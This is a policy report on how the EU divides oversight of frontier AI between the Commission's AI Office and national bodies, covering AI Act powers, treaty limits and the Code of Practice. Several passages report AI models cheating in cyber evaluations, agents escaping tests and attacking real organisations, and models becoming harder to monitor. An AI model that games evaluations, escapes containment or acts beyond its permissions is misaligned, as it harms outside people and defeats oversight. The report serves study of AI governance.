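# Who should monitor frontier AI in the European Union: Brussels, national governments, or both

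## What monitoring frontier AI involves and which European bodies do it

Frontier AI usually means the most capable general-purpose AI models and systems available or under development at a given time. A general-purpose model performs many tasks competently, and other companies can build it into their own products. The best known come from American companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic and from Chinese ones such as DeepSeek. The European Union began to enforce its rules on such models in August 2026. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) lists the large-scale risks that the European Commission, the EU's executive, named at the time: cyberattacks, manipulation that harms people, humans losing control of AI, damage to fundamental rights, and incidents involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

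Several European bodies now monitor frontier AI models or are preparing to. They have different powers and answer to different authorities, and there is no agreement on which should lead.

The term "frontier AI" has no fixed boundary because the most advanced models keep changing. EU officials use it, as in the European Commission's *AI Office publishes frontier AI expert findings* (2026), but their legal powers apply to a separate category, the general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, presumes that a model belongs to this category if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or individual arithmetic steps. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) links systemic risk to the most advanced models at any given time and to others with an equivalent impact. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office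 Can See the Choices*, objects that developers still partly decide what "frontier" means. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026), in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, worry about models outside the legal category, such as specialised genome models that could help someone design a dangerous pathogen. They want a security institute to examine these too, but warn that a very broad definition of "frontier" could overextend the institute.

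### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, including dangerous tasks such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In April 2026 the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, published *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which reports two kinds of test on a new model from Anthropic. In the shorter tests, the model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level tasks, none of which any model had completed before April 2025.

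The longer test, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network of about 20 machines with deliberately added flaws, running from first reconnaissance to full takeover. The engineers who built it estimate that a human expert would need 20 hours. The evaluators gave the model network access, directed it to attack, and let it try ten times, using up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt. The model completed the whole attack three times and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

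The simulated network had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so UK AISI claims only that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them. However, performance was still rising at the token limit, which suggests that a larger budget would have produced a higher score. By May, a later version of the same model had finished "The Last Ones" in six of ten attempts and a second, previously unsolved simulation in three of ten. UK AISI noted that capability can jump without a new model release, so a single test before launch will miss such jumps.

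Testing also carries risks. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, and it later disclosed that AI agents in a routine test had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. A testing body therefore needs a secure place to run tests as well as access to the model.

### Five tasks under one word

Monitoring covers five tasks: tracking capabilities across the industry, testing individual models, supervising developers, collecting incident reports, and warning governments and operators. These tasks require different skills and powers, so a government could give each to a different body.

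Tracking means comparing many models over time. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind the big American developers' closed models in cyber capability. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. Defenders can use the gap to estimate how long they have before attackers can run a comparable model without the developer's safeguards. Much of this work needs only released models, so a tracking body with engineers and computing time can do a good deal of it without legal powers.

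Testing an individual model is harder to arrange, especially before release, when only the developer has it. Testers may also need knowledge that governments keep secret, for instance about weapons. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* says that national institutes can play an important role in safety evaluations, partly because they have access to national security information.

Supervising a developer is legal work. According to the European Commission, providers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Developers that have signed the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary code for meeting these duties, describe their tests and safeguards in a Model Report. A supervisor has to read this report, decide whether it is good enough and order changes if it is not, which requires legally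 binding powers and procedures that will stand up in court.

Incident reports come mainly from the companies. *The EU's Real AI Leverage* (Christoph, 2026) explains that providers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which supervises these models for the Commission, and to national authorities, with deadlines that depend on severity. The receiving body does not need a laboratory, but it needs a known address, a common reporting format and staff who will follow up on missing answers. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission was following up in late 2026 and had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had happened, where the EU was affected and what the companies had changed in response.

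A warning has to reach the organisations that can act on it, such as ministries, banks, hospitals and grid operators, in a form they can use. UK AISI ended its Mythos results with advice to organisations on security updates, access controls and logging, and referred them to the country's National Cyber Security Centre. The right body for this task is one that these organisations already know and that can handle secrets, even if it has never tested a model.

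Christoph describes evaluation, documentation and incident reporting as a pipeline in which tests produce claims about risk, documents are used to communicate those claims, and incidents are used to find where the tests and documents fell short. The drawback of splitting these tasks among different bodies is that they have to share findings with one another, which confidentiality rules can prevent.

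### The bodies

The *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office* (2024) places the AI Office inside the Commission's directorate-general for digital policy, so the office answers to the Commission and has no independent board. It develops evaluation methods, follows emerging risks and investigates breaches of the rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures. It also promotes the use of AI in European industry, according to the Commission's *European AI Office* page.

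The AI Board consists of representatives of the member states, who answer to their own governments. According to the European Commission, it advises on the application of the AI Act and coordinates national authorities, and the AI Office is its secretariat. The Board has some formal influence, since it joined the Commission in confirming that the Code of Practice is an adequate way to show compliance, but it cannot test a model or give orders to a developer. In November 2026 it adopted rules for electing its chair to a two-year term.

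The Scientific Panel consists of 60 independent experts, whom the Commission appointed in June 2026 for renewable two-year terms. They advise the AI Office and national authorities and can issue a qualified alert, a formal warning to the AI Office that a model may pose a systemic risk. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires at least four-fifths of the members to come from the European Economic Area, which consists of the EU states and three other countries. Each of these countries should have at least one national on the panel if a suitable candidate applies, and none may have more than three.

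The panel only just clears that threshold. Going by the members listed in the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*, 47 are nationals of EU states, with at least one from each of the 27, two come from Norway and Iceland, and 11 come from elsewhere, including the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Most work in academia. Members serve in a personal capacity and may not have a job or contract with an AI provider that could compromise their independence. They nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. An alert needs a simple majority, which on a full panel means 31 votes.

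ENISA, the EU Agency for Cybersecurity, has its own management board, on which the member states and the Commission sit. It does not supervise AI developers. According to the European Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026), however, it has a permanent seat in the Advisory Forum, a body of industry, academic and civil-society members that also advises on the AI Act. Under a July 2026 plan, ENISA is to help set the conditions for European organisations' access to advanced AI for cyber defence.

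The Joint Research Centre is the Commission's in-house science service. It shares the secretariat of the Scientific Panel with the AI Office and has done research for the Office on what should count as a general-purpose model. The Brussels Times' *EU action plan targets AI misuse* reports that the centre and ENISA will create a secure platform for testing AI in cybersecurity, including in simulated environments.

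Each member state designates national competent authorities to apply the AI Act on its territory, and these authorities are accountable within their national systems. They mainly oversee AI systems, the products that models are built into, and they are not required to be able to test a frontier model. Germany's central authority is the Federal Network Agency, best known for regulating telecoms and energy. National authorities can ask the Scientific Panel for help with enforcement.

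National AI security institutes evaluate advanced models and advise their own governments, usually without power to regulate. France has INESIA, which combines the work of several existing public bodies. Germany decided to create its institute in June 2026 and has started with a small core of staff from the Federal Network Agency and the federal cybersecurity office. According to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*, the institute's first purpose is to assess how advanced models affect cybersecurity in Germany.

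UK AISI is outside the EU and answers to the British government. It is the usual point of comparison because it has tested frontier models in chemistry, biology, persuasion and cyberattacks since 2023, largely through voluntary arrangements with developers. In June 2026 it published a joint statement on cooperation with Germany.

The table sets these bodies against the five tasks, including work that has only been announced.

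| Body | Tracking capabilities | Testing models | Supervising developers | Collecting incident reports | Warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Yes | Yes, with power to require access | Yes | Yes | Receives the Panel's alerts |
| AI Board | Discusses findings | No | Advises | No | Can pass information between governments |
| Scientific Panel | Advises | Members may test for the Commission | Advises | No | Alerts the AI Office |
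| ENISA | Cybersecurity only | Platform planned | No | Not under the AI Act | Cybersecurity guidance |
| Joint Research Centre | Research | Methods; platform planned | No | No | No |
| National competent authorities | No set task | No set task | AI systems on the national market | Yes | National market |
| National institutes | Yes | By agreement | No | No formal role | Advise their governments |
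| UK AISI | Yes | By agreement | No | Discloses incidents in its own tests | Government and public |

### Regulators and institutes

A regulator can compel developers to cooperate. If a developer refuses to answer the AI Office, the Commission can fine the company or cut off its access to the EU market, and AP adds that the Commission may interview staff during investigations. An institute has none of these powers, so it can test a model only if the developer agrees or the model is already public.

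Pralle and colleagues explain why a government might choose this despite the apparent disadvantage. Before sharing an unreleased model, developers want to know whether they are dealing with a scientific partner or with a body that may later use what it learns against them. In Germany, for example, the Federal Network Agency enforces the AI Act and also hosts part of the new institute, so a company could fear that its voluntary disclosures will prompt the agency to ask the Commission for enforcement. Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might give such authorities only general findings, and nothing about a particular developer. This would protect trust, but the people who can order a fix might not learn which model needs one.

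Voluntary agreements can also fail to secure access, and the same article cites reports that UK AISI has had trouble getting models before release. Compelling providers to disclose information does not reveal everything either. Martino Lena argues that safety claims rest on judgements, such as when to stop testing, that providers do not have to disclose as decisions.

Regulators and AI institutes are less distinct in practice than their names suggest. The EU belongs to the international network of AI institutes alongside France and the United Kingdom, although its AI Office is a regulator. *Looking ahead* (Thurnherr, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) finds that the AI Office and UK AISI have overlapping mandates, and sorts the possible relationships between them into collaboration, coordination, communication and separation.

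Proposals for the EU divide into four views:

- The AI Office should lead, since it already supervises the developers and can compel them to cooperate.
- National institutes should lead, because national security belongs to the member states and developers may be more open with a body that cannot fine them; Grimm, in *Getting frontier access*, thinks such institutes could prove central to Europe's access to frontier models.
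- A network should share the work among the AI Office and the national institutes, in line with the closer cooperation that Henna Virkkunen, the Commissioner for technology, called for according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*.
- A separate EU evaluation body should test models for everyone and leave enforcement to the AI Office, a role for which the evaluation capacity that the Commission plans for 2027 could be a starting point.

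## Which powers EU law gives the Commission and which it leaves to member states

Under the AI Act, only the European Commission can enforce the duties of companies that develop general-purpose AI models, but the Act does not make it the only body that can test those models. The legal position of national institutes therefore depends on which activities count as enforcement, and on how far a government can rely on its responsibility for national security when a developer refuses to cooperate.

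The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the 2024 Act. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's consolidated text, marks each change. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks digital legislation, lists the amendments as entering into force on 27 July 2026 and the AI Office's new exclusive powers over certain AI systems as starting on 2 August. The amendments barely change the articles on models, but they change who supervises the products built on those models.

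### Powers over models

The Commission decides which models count as posing systemic risk. Under Articles 51 and 52, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act presumes it has if its training compute exceeds a set threshold. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition, or of learning that it will, so the notice can arrive before training has finished. The developer may argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission may reject the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a qualified alert from the Scientific Panel. The developer must then wait at least six months before requesting a reassessment.

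Novelli, Hacker and colleagues (2024), in *A Robust Governance for the AI Act*, expected developers to fight such designations in court, especially for models below the threshold. They pointed to Zalando and Amazon, which contested their classification as very large online platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. A company with enough money could likewise go to court to delay the stricter duties. The 2026 amendments neither changed this procedure nor closed its main gap. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so the specialised genome models that worry Pralle and colleagues stay outside the category however dangerous they are.

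Article 53 sets duties for all general-purpose models, with some exemptions for open-source ones, and Article 55 adds duties such as evaluation and incident reporting for models with systemic risk. Under Article 53, developers must keep technical documentation that includes their evaluation results, inform companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. They must also cooperate with the AI Office and national competent authorities and give either the technical documentation on request, but only the Commission can punish a developer for withholding it.

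The amendments shifted some influence over the Code of Practice to the Commission. Previously the AI Office and the AI Board together assessed whether a code covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The Commission now makes that assessment itself, taking "utmost account" of the Board's opinion.

Article 88 of the AI Act gives the Commission "exclusive powers to supervise and enforce" the chapter on general-purpose models, and the Commission entrusts this work to the AI Office. The Office has no separate legal existence, because the Act defines every reference to it as a reference to the Commission. Article 88 also preserves the division of competences between the EU and its member states under the treaties, which gives national governments some basis to object if they think the Commission has gone too far.

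Under Article 91, the Commission can request a developer's documentation and any further information it needs to check compliance. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the company first. If this information is not enough, or if the Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model under Article 92. The Commission can then demand access through an API (the interface through which software uses a model) or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to do the testing. The Office must consult the AI Board before an evaluation, but the Board cannot veto it.

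Under Article 93, the Commission can request mitigation measures if an evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk. It can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Article 101 lets the Commission fine a developer that does not comply with these requests. The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of global annual turnover. For smaller companies, the maximum is €15 million if that is higher.

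Article 93 lets the Commission directly request compliance with Articles 53 and 54, which cover general duties and representatives for foreign developers, but it does not mention the systemic-risk duties in Article 55. To make a developer reduce a systemic risk, the Commission needs an evaluation that supports its concern, unless it goes straight to restricting the model or relies on a fine. Requiring developers to reduce risks is likely to be the measure a regulator needs most often, and one without good testers would struggle to use it.

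It is not obvious how much the AI Office could demand for a model that a company is still developing. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market. But Article 55 requires developers to assess risks that may stem from a model's development, and the duty to notify can arise before release. If a company never offers its model in the EU, the Office has very little legal basis to act. The Action Plan calls for more testing before release but relies on external evaluators and creates no new power to compel access.

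### Systems built on a developer's own model

Article 75 deals with AI systems whose provider also made the underlying model, such as ChatGPT, which runs on OpenAI's own GPT models.

The 2024 version of the article gave the AI Office power to supervise such systems but did not describe that power as exclusive. The amended article makes the power exclusive and extends it to systems built on a model from another company in the same corporate group. It also covers systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine, such as a chatbot inside a major social network. The Office supervises the providers of these systems, but it supervises organisations that use them only if they belong to the provider's group. A hospital that buys access to a chatbot therefore still answers to its national authority.

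According to the European Parliament, national authorities should remain responsible in certain cases, particularly where a sector already has its own supervision. These exceptions cover AI in regulated products such as medical devices, high-risk systems for critical infrastructure and the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by police forces, border authorities and financial institutions. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, from Slovenia's communications regulator AKOS, presents most of these exceptions as a reduction in the AI Office's remit. Combined with the new exclusivity, the change gives the Office sole control of a more clearly defined area.

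The amendments also gave the Office tools for systems that it lacks for models:

| | General-purpose models (Articles 88–94 and 101) | Systems under Article 75 |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Request, with fines for false or incomplete answers | Voluntary request or binding decision |
| Access | Through APIs or other technical means, including source code | Order to provide access and explanations |
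| Inspection of premises | No express power | Premises in the EU, which officials may also seal |
| Daily penalties for refusal | None | Up to 5% of average daily turnover |
| Outside help | Independent experts | Independent experts and, if their authority agrees, national investigators |
| Answer to a national authority's request for action | No deadline | Within four months |

This is odd, because the Office has stronger powers over the chatbot than over the model, and most of the danger from a frontier model comes from the model itself. But the big developers sell chatbots built on their own models, so the Office can often use both sets of powers on the same company. Still, officials can enter only premises in the EU, and American companies do much of their development in the United States. The Office may also use the information it collects with these powers for the purposes of the AI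 Act only, which would make it difficult to pass a company's files to a security service.

### What national authorities supervise

Most AI systems come from companies that build on someone else's model or use no general-purpose model. Member states supervise these systems through their market surveillance authorities, which check whether products on sale follow the rules. These authorities also supervise most organisations that use AI systems.

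National authorities can restrict AI systems, but the Commission can overrule them. Under Article 82, a national authority can make a company remove a danger to health, safety or fundamental rights even if its high-risk system complies with the Act. The Commission then decides whether the measure is justified. For a restriction on a system that breaks the rules, the Commission normally decides within six months if another member state objects or the Commission considers the restriction contrary to EU law. If it upholds the restriction, all member states must act against the system. Otherwise, the national authority must withdraw the restriction.

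Much of this work has yet to begin. The amendments postponed the main duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 for sensitive uses, such as recruitment and critical infrastructure, and until August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay gives countries that have been slow to set up their authorities some more time.

When the problem lies in the underlying model, a national authority has to ask the Commission for help. Article 88 allows it to request that the Commission use its powers over the developer, if this is necessary and proportionate for the authority's own work. If the authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, Article 75(3) lets it ask the AI Office to obtain that information. The Office then has 30 days to supply what it considers relevant. For systems that only the Office supervises, the 2026 amendments allow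 an authority with good reason to suspect an infringement to send the Office a reasoned request. The Office must reply within four months and explain whether it will act.

An open-weight model with similar cyber abilities could appear within those four months, given the gap that UK AISI measured, and restricting the first model would then achieve much less. The Office can reply sooner, and the Act requires it to act "without undue delay", but a national authority cannot order it to reply faster.

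### Limits in the treaties

The EU's legislators chose to give the Commission "exclusive powers" to enforce the AI Act's rules on models, and they could change that arrangement without changing the treaties. These powers are different from what the treaties call an exclusive competence, an area such as customs in which only the EU may legislate. The Act rests on the internal market, a competence that the EU shares with its member states.

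Where the EU and member states share powers, the subsidiarity test in Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union (TEU) lets the EU act only if member states cannot achieve the aim well enough and the EU can do better because of the scale or effects of the action. EU supervision of frontier developers passes this test fairly easily, because a developer sells the same model in 27 countries, and 27 separate rulings on its safety would be costly and could contradict one another. The case for EU action is weaker for model tests that use one country's secret intelligence, or for advice to that country's own ministries.

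The same article requires proportionality, meaning that EU action must go no further than its aim requires. An EU ban on voluntary testing by national institutes would be hard to defend as proportionate, since the Commission can enforce the Act without one. Neither principle allows a government to ignore an adopted EU law. A government that thinks a law goes too far has to challenge it before the Court of Justice.

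Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows the EU to harmonise national rules so that the internal market works. The EU used it as the legal basis for the July amendments. In its 2000 judgment on tobacco advertising, the Court of Justice held that Article 114 does not give the EU a general power to regulate the market. A law based on it must genuinely improve the conditions for trade or competition. Article 114 therefore suits common rules for selling AI models, but it would be a poor basis for an EU service that tested models mainly to gather intelligence or protect armies, even apart from the limits on delegating power to EU agencies.

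National security is the strongest limit on the Commission's powers. Article 4(2) TEU leaves it as the sole responsibility of each member state, and under Article 2(3) of the AI Act, the Act does not affect member states' competences in this area. This protection applies whatever type of body a state entrusts with the work, so it could cover a civilian institute as well as an intelligence service.

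Article 2(3) also excludes AI systems that companies or governments sell or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. This exclusion is narrow because it does not mention models and does not cover products that also have civilian customers. A general-purpose model sold on the open market remains subject to the Act even if an army also uses it.

### What the Court held in La Quadrature du Net

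In the leading case on national security and EU law, La Quadrature du Net, a French digital-rights group, and other organisations challenged French rules that required communications companies to keep customers' phone and internet records. France and several other governments argued that such rules protected national security and therefore lay outside EU law.

The Court of Justice rejected that argument in October 2020, in Case C-511/18 and two joined cases. It accepted that member states decide what their essential security interests are and how to protect them. But it held that a measure does not fall outside EU law merely because a government adopted it to protect national security.

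The EU directive on privacy in electronic communications applies when a state orders companies to keep or hand over data, because it regulates what those companies do with data. It does not apply when a state intercepts communications itself without imposing duties on the companies that carry them, although national constitutional law and the European Convention on Human Rights still apply.

The security purpose still mattered when the Court considered whether the French rules could be justified, because protecting national security can justify more serious intrusions than fighting crime can. A state facing a serious present or foreseeable threat may order companies to keep everyone's communications data for a limited period, as long as a court or independent body can review the order.

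Applied to AI, this reasoning puts a government that tests a model with its own staff in a stronger position than one that orders a developer to hand it over. The comparison is not exact, because the directive in that case excluded certain state "activities", while the AI Act protects member states' "competences" regardless of who does the work. A government could argue that the AI Act's wording is broader and also covers orders to companies. The Commission could answer that the Court derived its general principle from Article 4(2) TEU, and that an exemption from the AI Act leaves the rest of EU law in force. The Commission's argument looks stronger, because a developer resisting an order could rely on its freedom to provide services and its fundamental rights without invoking the AI Act.

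### Can a member state test a model or force a developer to hand it over?

On any ordinary reading of the Act, an institute may lawfully test a model by agreement with its developer. Article 88 reserves supervision and enforcement for the Commission, and the institute does neither, because it does not rule on whether the developer has complied and cannot impose a penalty. The Commission does not appear to see a conflict either, since it wants its planned evaluation capacity to build on expertise in the member states.

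The agreement has to be voluntary, though. A government that required a national institute's approval before companies could sell a model on its territory would be running its own licensing scheme alongside the EU's rules. One aim of the AI Act, stated in its opening recital, is to stop member states from restricting AI systems in ways the Act does not authorise. The recital refers to systems, but the argument applies at least as well to models, because the EU has completely centralised enforcement of the rules for them.

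A general national law that required every frontier developer to submit its models for safety testing would have the same problem. It would overlap with Articles 55 and 92 but let a different authority decide when to demand access. After *La Quadrature du Net*, calling it a security law would not be enough to avoid this problem, because a court would probably look at what the law did, and a permanent duty for all new models looks like market regulation.

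A narrower order is more likely to be lawful. Suppose a security service has evidence that a hostile group is using a particular model to attack the power grid, and national law lets the service demand technical help from companies. The AI Act should not block the order, because Article 2(3) preserves the state's competence over national security. The government would still have to show that the order was necessary and proportionate under other EU law. A specific threat, a time limit and review by a court would all help. This is inferred from a judgment about communications data, and the Court could treat access to an AI model differently.

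An authority that lawfully orders a company to provide a model for testing may still not get it. If an American company keeps the model and the relevant staff in the United States, a French or German authority can put pressure only on its European subsidiary, which may have no access to an unreleased version. The Commission has a similar problem, but it can threaten to restrict sales in the whole EU.

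### Example: a model with strong cyberattack abilities

Suppose an American developer releases a model in the EU that can break into company networks without human help. The developer offers the model through its own chatbot and lets other companies build products on it.

The AI Office can check that the developer has notified the Commission of the model, then request its test results and a description of its safeguards. It can consult the AI Board, demand access and run its own attacks on a simulated network. If the results are alarming enough, the Commission can request mitigation measures. The Code of Practice mentions releasing the model in stages as one option, which could mean starting with trusted security teams. The developer can offer commitments instead, and the Commission can make them binding. Under the general rules on product supervision, the company normally has at least ten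 working days to respond before the Commission imposes a measure, except in urgent cases. The Commission can then restrict or recall the model, and fine the developer for breaking the rules. For the chatbot, the Office could also inspect the company's European premises. If the developer has published the model's weights, a recall will not remove the copies people have already downloaded.

A national authority such as Germany's Federal Network Agency cannot fine the developer for breaching its duties for the model or use the AI Act to ban the model in Germany. It can request the technical documentation, ask the Commission to step in, and act directly against another company that builds an unlawful product on the model. Outside the AI Act, national cybersecurity authorities can help protect the likely victims of an attack. Under the NIS2 Directive, the EU's main cybersecurity law for critical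 sectors, they can order important operators in energy, banking, health and 15 other sectors to fix weaknesses in their defences. This would often be quicker than changing the model.

A national institute can test the released version of a model as soon as it has an account, within the developer's terms of use, or arrange with the developer for deeper access with the safeguards switched off. It can combine the results with classified information about the country's networks and advise ministers on what to protect first. It cannot order the developer to change anything. If it gives its findings to the AI Office, the Office can use them as grounds for its own evaluation. But Article 346 TFEU allows a member state to withhold information if it considers that disclosure would harm its essential security interests, so the Commission may have to repeat a member state's test before it can act on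 the result.

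## The case for the AI Office in the lead

If the AI Office led, it would choose which models to test, keep the central record of risks and incidents, and pass its findings to the member states. National institutes could still run tests for their own governments.

The main argument for putting the AI Office in the lead is that the Commission can require companies to hand over information, while a national institute can only request it. This power matters most when a company's own tests have gone badly, because the company then has the most reason to withhold the results.

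The size of the EU market adds to this power. The Record's *EU unveils cyber plan to reduce reliance on foreign AI systems* reports that the market has about 450 million customers and that no frontier developer has its headquarters in the EU. Access to those customers is therefore the main thing Europe can withhold, and Germany, the largest member state, has less than a fifth of them. The Commission can also bring developers into talks. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, announced in September 2026 that she wanted to convene the laboratories working on the most advanced models, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?* (2026).

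This leverage works much better on companies than on their governments. Earlier in 2026, the United States restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and EU customers lost access until it lifted the restrictions, according to The Record. Threatening to close the European market has little effect when the developer's own government has forbidden it to share the model.

Supporters can also point out that a model has the same abilities in Lisbon as in Helsinki, so one good evaluation can serve every member state. Skilled testers are scarce, and the European Commission acknowledges in its Action Plan that most leading organisations that test models before release are outside the EU. If each government hired its own team, many would repeat one another's work. This argument is weaker for tests that depend on local knowledge, such as how well a model could attack one country's power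 grid.

Finally, the AI Office covers countries that have no institute. A hospital in Malta is exposed to the same models as a hospital in Paris, but France's institute works for the French government. Without a strong AI Office, Malta would depend on whatever its larger neighbours chose to share.

### Who argues for it

The Commission comes closest to this position. When it presented the Action Plan in July, Virkkunen told reporters that the plan would bring no new legislation and that the focus would be on enforcing existing rules. Brando Benifei, an Italian member of the European Parliament, helped lead the negotiations on the AI Act. In 2025 he told IAPP, a professional association, that the credibility of Europe's framework depended on the AI Office providing "robust oversight" and "real consequences for non-compliance". Neither of them has asked national institutes to stand aside.

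Others only want the Commission to use the powers it already has. CERNAI, a research centre at the University of Pavia, describes an open letter to von der Leyen and Virkkunen that called for the Commission to make full use of its enforcement powers over models with systemic risk. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and several members of the European Parliament signed it. Someone could agree with that request and still want national institutes to do most of the testing, since they can supply the evidence the Commission needs to enforce the rules.

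Calls for European unity can also be mistaken for support for the AI Office. When Hungary's technology minister said in December 2026 that the EU should speak with one voice, he was talking about an international agreement, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*, which relays a Politico report.

### How information reaches the AI Office

Most of the Office's information about a frontier model comes through the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which is a series of commitments.

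A developer that signs the chapter starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, a general account of how it manages risk. The developer defines tiers of risk and the safeguards each tier would require, estimates when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier it has reached so far, and explains whether input from governments affects its decisions. It must confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to give the AI Office an unredacted copy. The Office may therefore have only about a week to read the document before release.

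Before release, the developer also carries out a full risk assessment. It identifies the risks, analyses them with tests and other evidence, and decides whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. It describes this process in the Model Report, which the AI Office must receive before the model goes on the market, according to the law firm BCLP. The company writes its own criteria for what is acceptable, so a Model Report can show that a model met those criteria, but the Office still has to judge whether they were strict enough.

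External evaluators provide a second view, and the developer must send the Office any available reports from them along with the Model Report. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says a developer is exempt from the duty to use such evaluators if it shows either that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the Code or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The shortage of testers in Europe could make the second exemption easy to claim. The Commission plans to publish criteria for who counts as qualified.

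The Decoder reported that an early draft of the Code named the AI Office as a possible tester of models before release. In the final version, the developer appoints the evaluator, so the Office mostly reads the results of tests it did not design.

After release, the developer has to monitor how people use the model and report serious incidents. According to BCLP, the deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. Samwald and colleagues state in their chapter that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. They also ask companies to keep relevant records before anything goes wrong, since the evidence may be scattered or overwritten by the time a company notices an incident. The developer must review its Framework at least once a year, and sooner if an incident or near miss suggests that its risks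 are no longer acceptable.

The Commission has a tool that lets AI workers report illegal conduct in confidence, according to AP. These reports do not go through the company's management.

A company can withdraw from the Code at any time. In April 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI among the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and DeepSeek were not on the list.

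Developers that have not signed the Code have the same legal duties as those that have, but must show in another way that they meet them. The European Commission's *General FAQ* suggests a gap analysis, which compares a company's own measures with those in the Code. It also warns that these companies may receive more requests for information and model access, because the AI Office will know less about them. The Office would therefore rely most on its formal powers when monitoring developers that have not signed.

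CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that EU regulators will presume that a company following the Code complies with the Act. But the Code's own text says that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so the Office can still investigate companies that have signed it.

### What the Office has done since August 2026

The Commission first used its new powers in the last week of August, when it asked developers of some of the most advanced models how they stop people or AI from stealing a model, how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with outside safety advice, and how they monitor use after release. Virkkunen described the requests in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The Commission left out some developers with which it had already been in close contact. A company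 that ignores a request can expect a second one, and then a fine.

It is unclear how many companies received the questions about safety. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) describes a review of safety and security replies from more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, but Euractiv's more detailed account gives that figure for a separate set of questions about copyright. Virkkunen said in Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques* that every company that received the August requests had replied by 9 November, and the Office was analysing the answers.

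By then the Office was also looking into a series of incidents in which AI agents had escaped from tests and attacked outside organisations. Virkkunen raised the incidents at a meeting of the Scientific Panel on 9 October, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Three days later, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) reported that the Commission was demanding answers from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies had volunteered documents, but the Office found them insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report.

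On 6 November the Office sent both companies further questions. It asked how many incidents there had been, what effects they had in Europe, and which models had caused them. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk notes. If those reports are right, the whole system of supervision is affected, because the Office relies on developers to watch their models and report what goes wrong. Developers can report little if they cannot follow what their models are doing.

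By early December the Commission had announced no formal evaluation of a model, no order to reduce a risk and no fine under the rules for general-purpose models. Some news reports had called the October requests an investigation, but Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* quotes a spokesperson as saying that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" to the two companies. The article's unnamed sources expected formal proceedings against both in December or January. The Office has therefore shown that it can get replies, but not yet that it can test whether they are true or make a company change a model.

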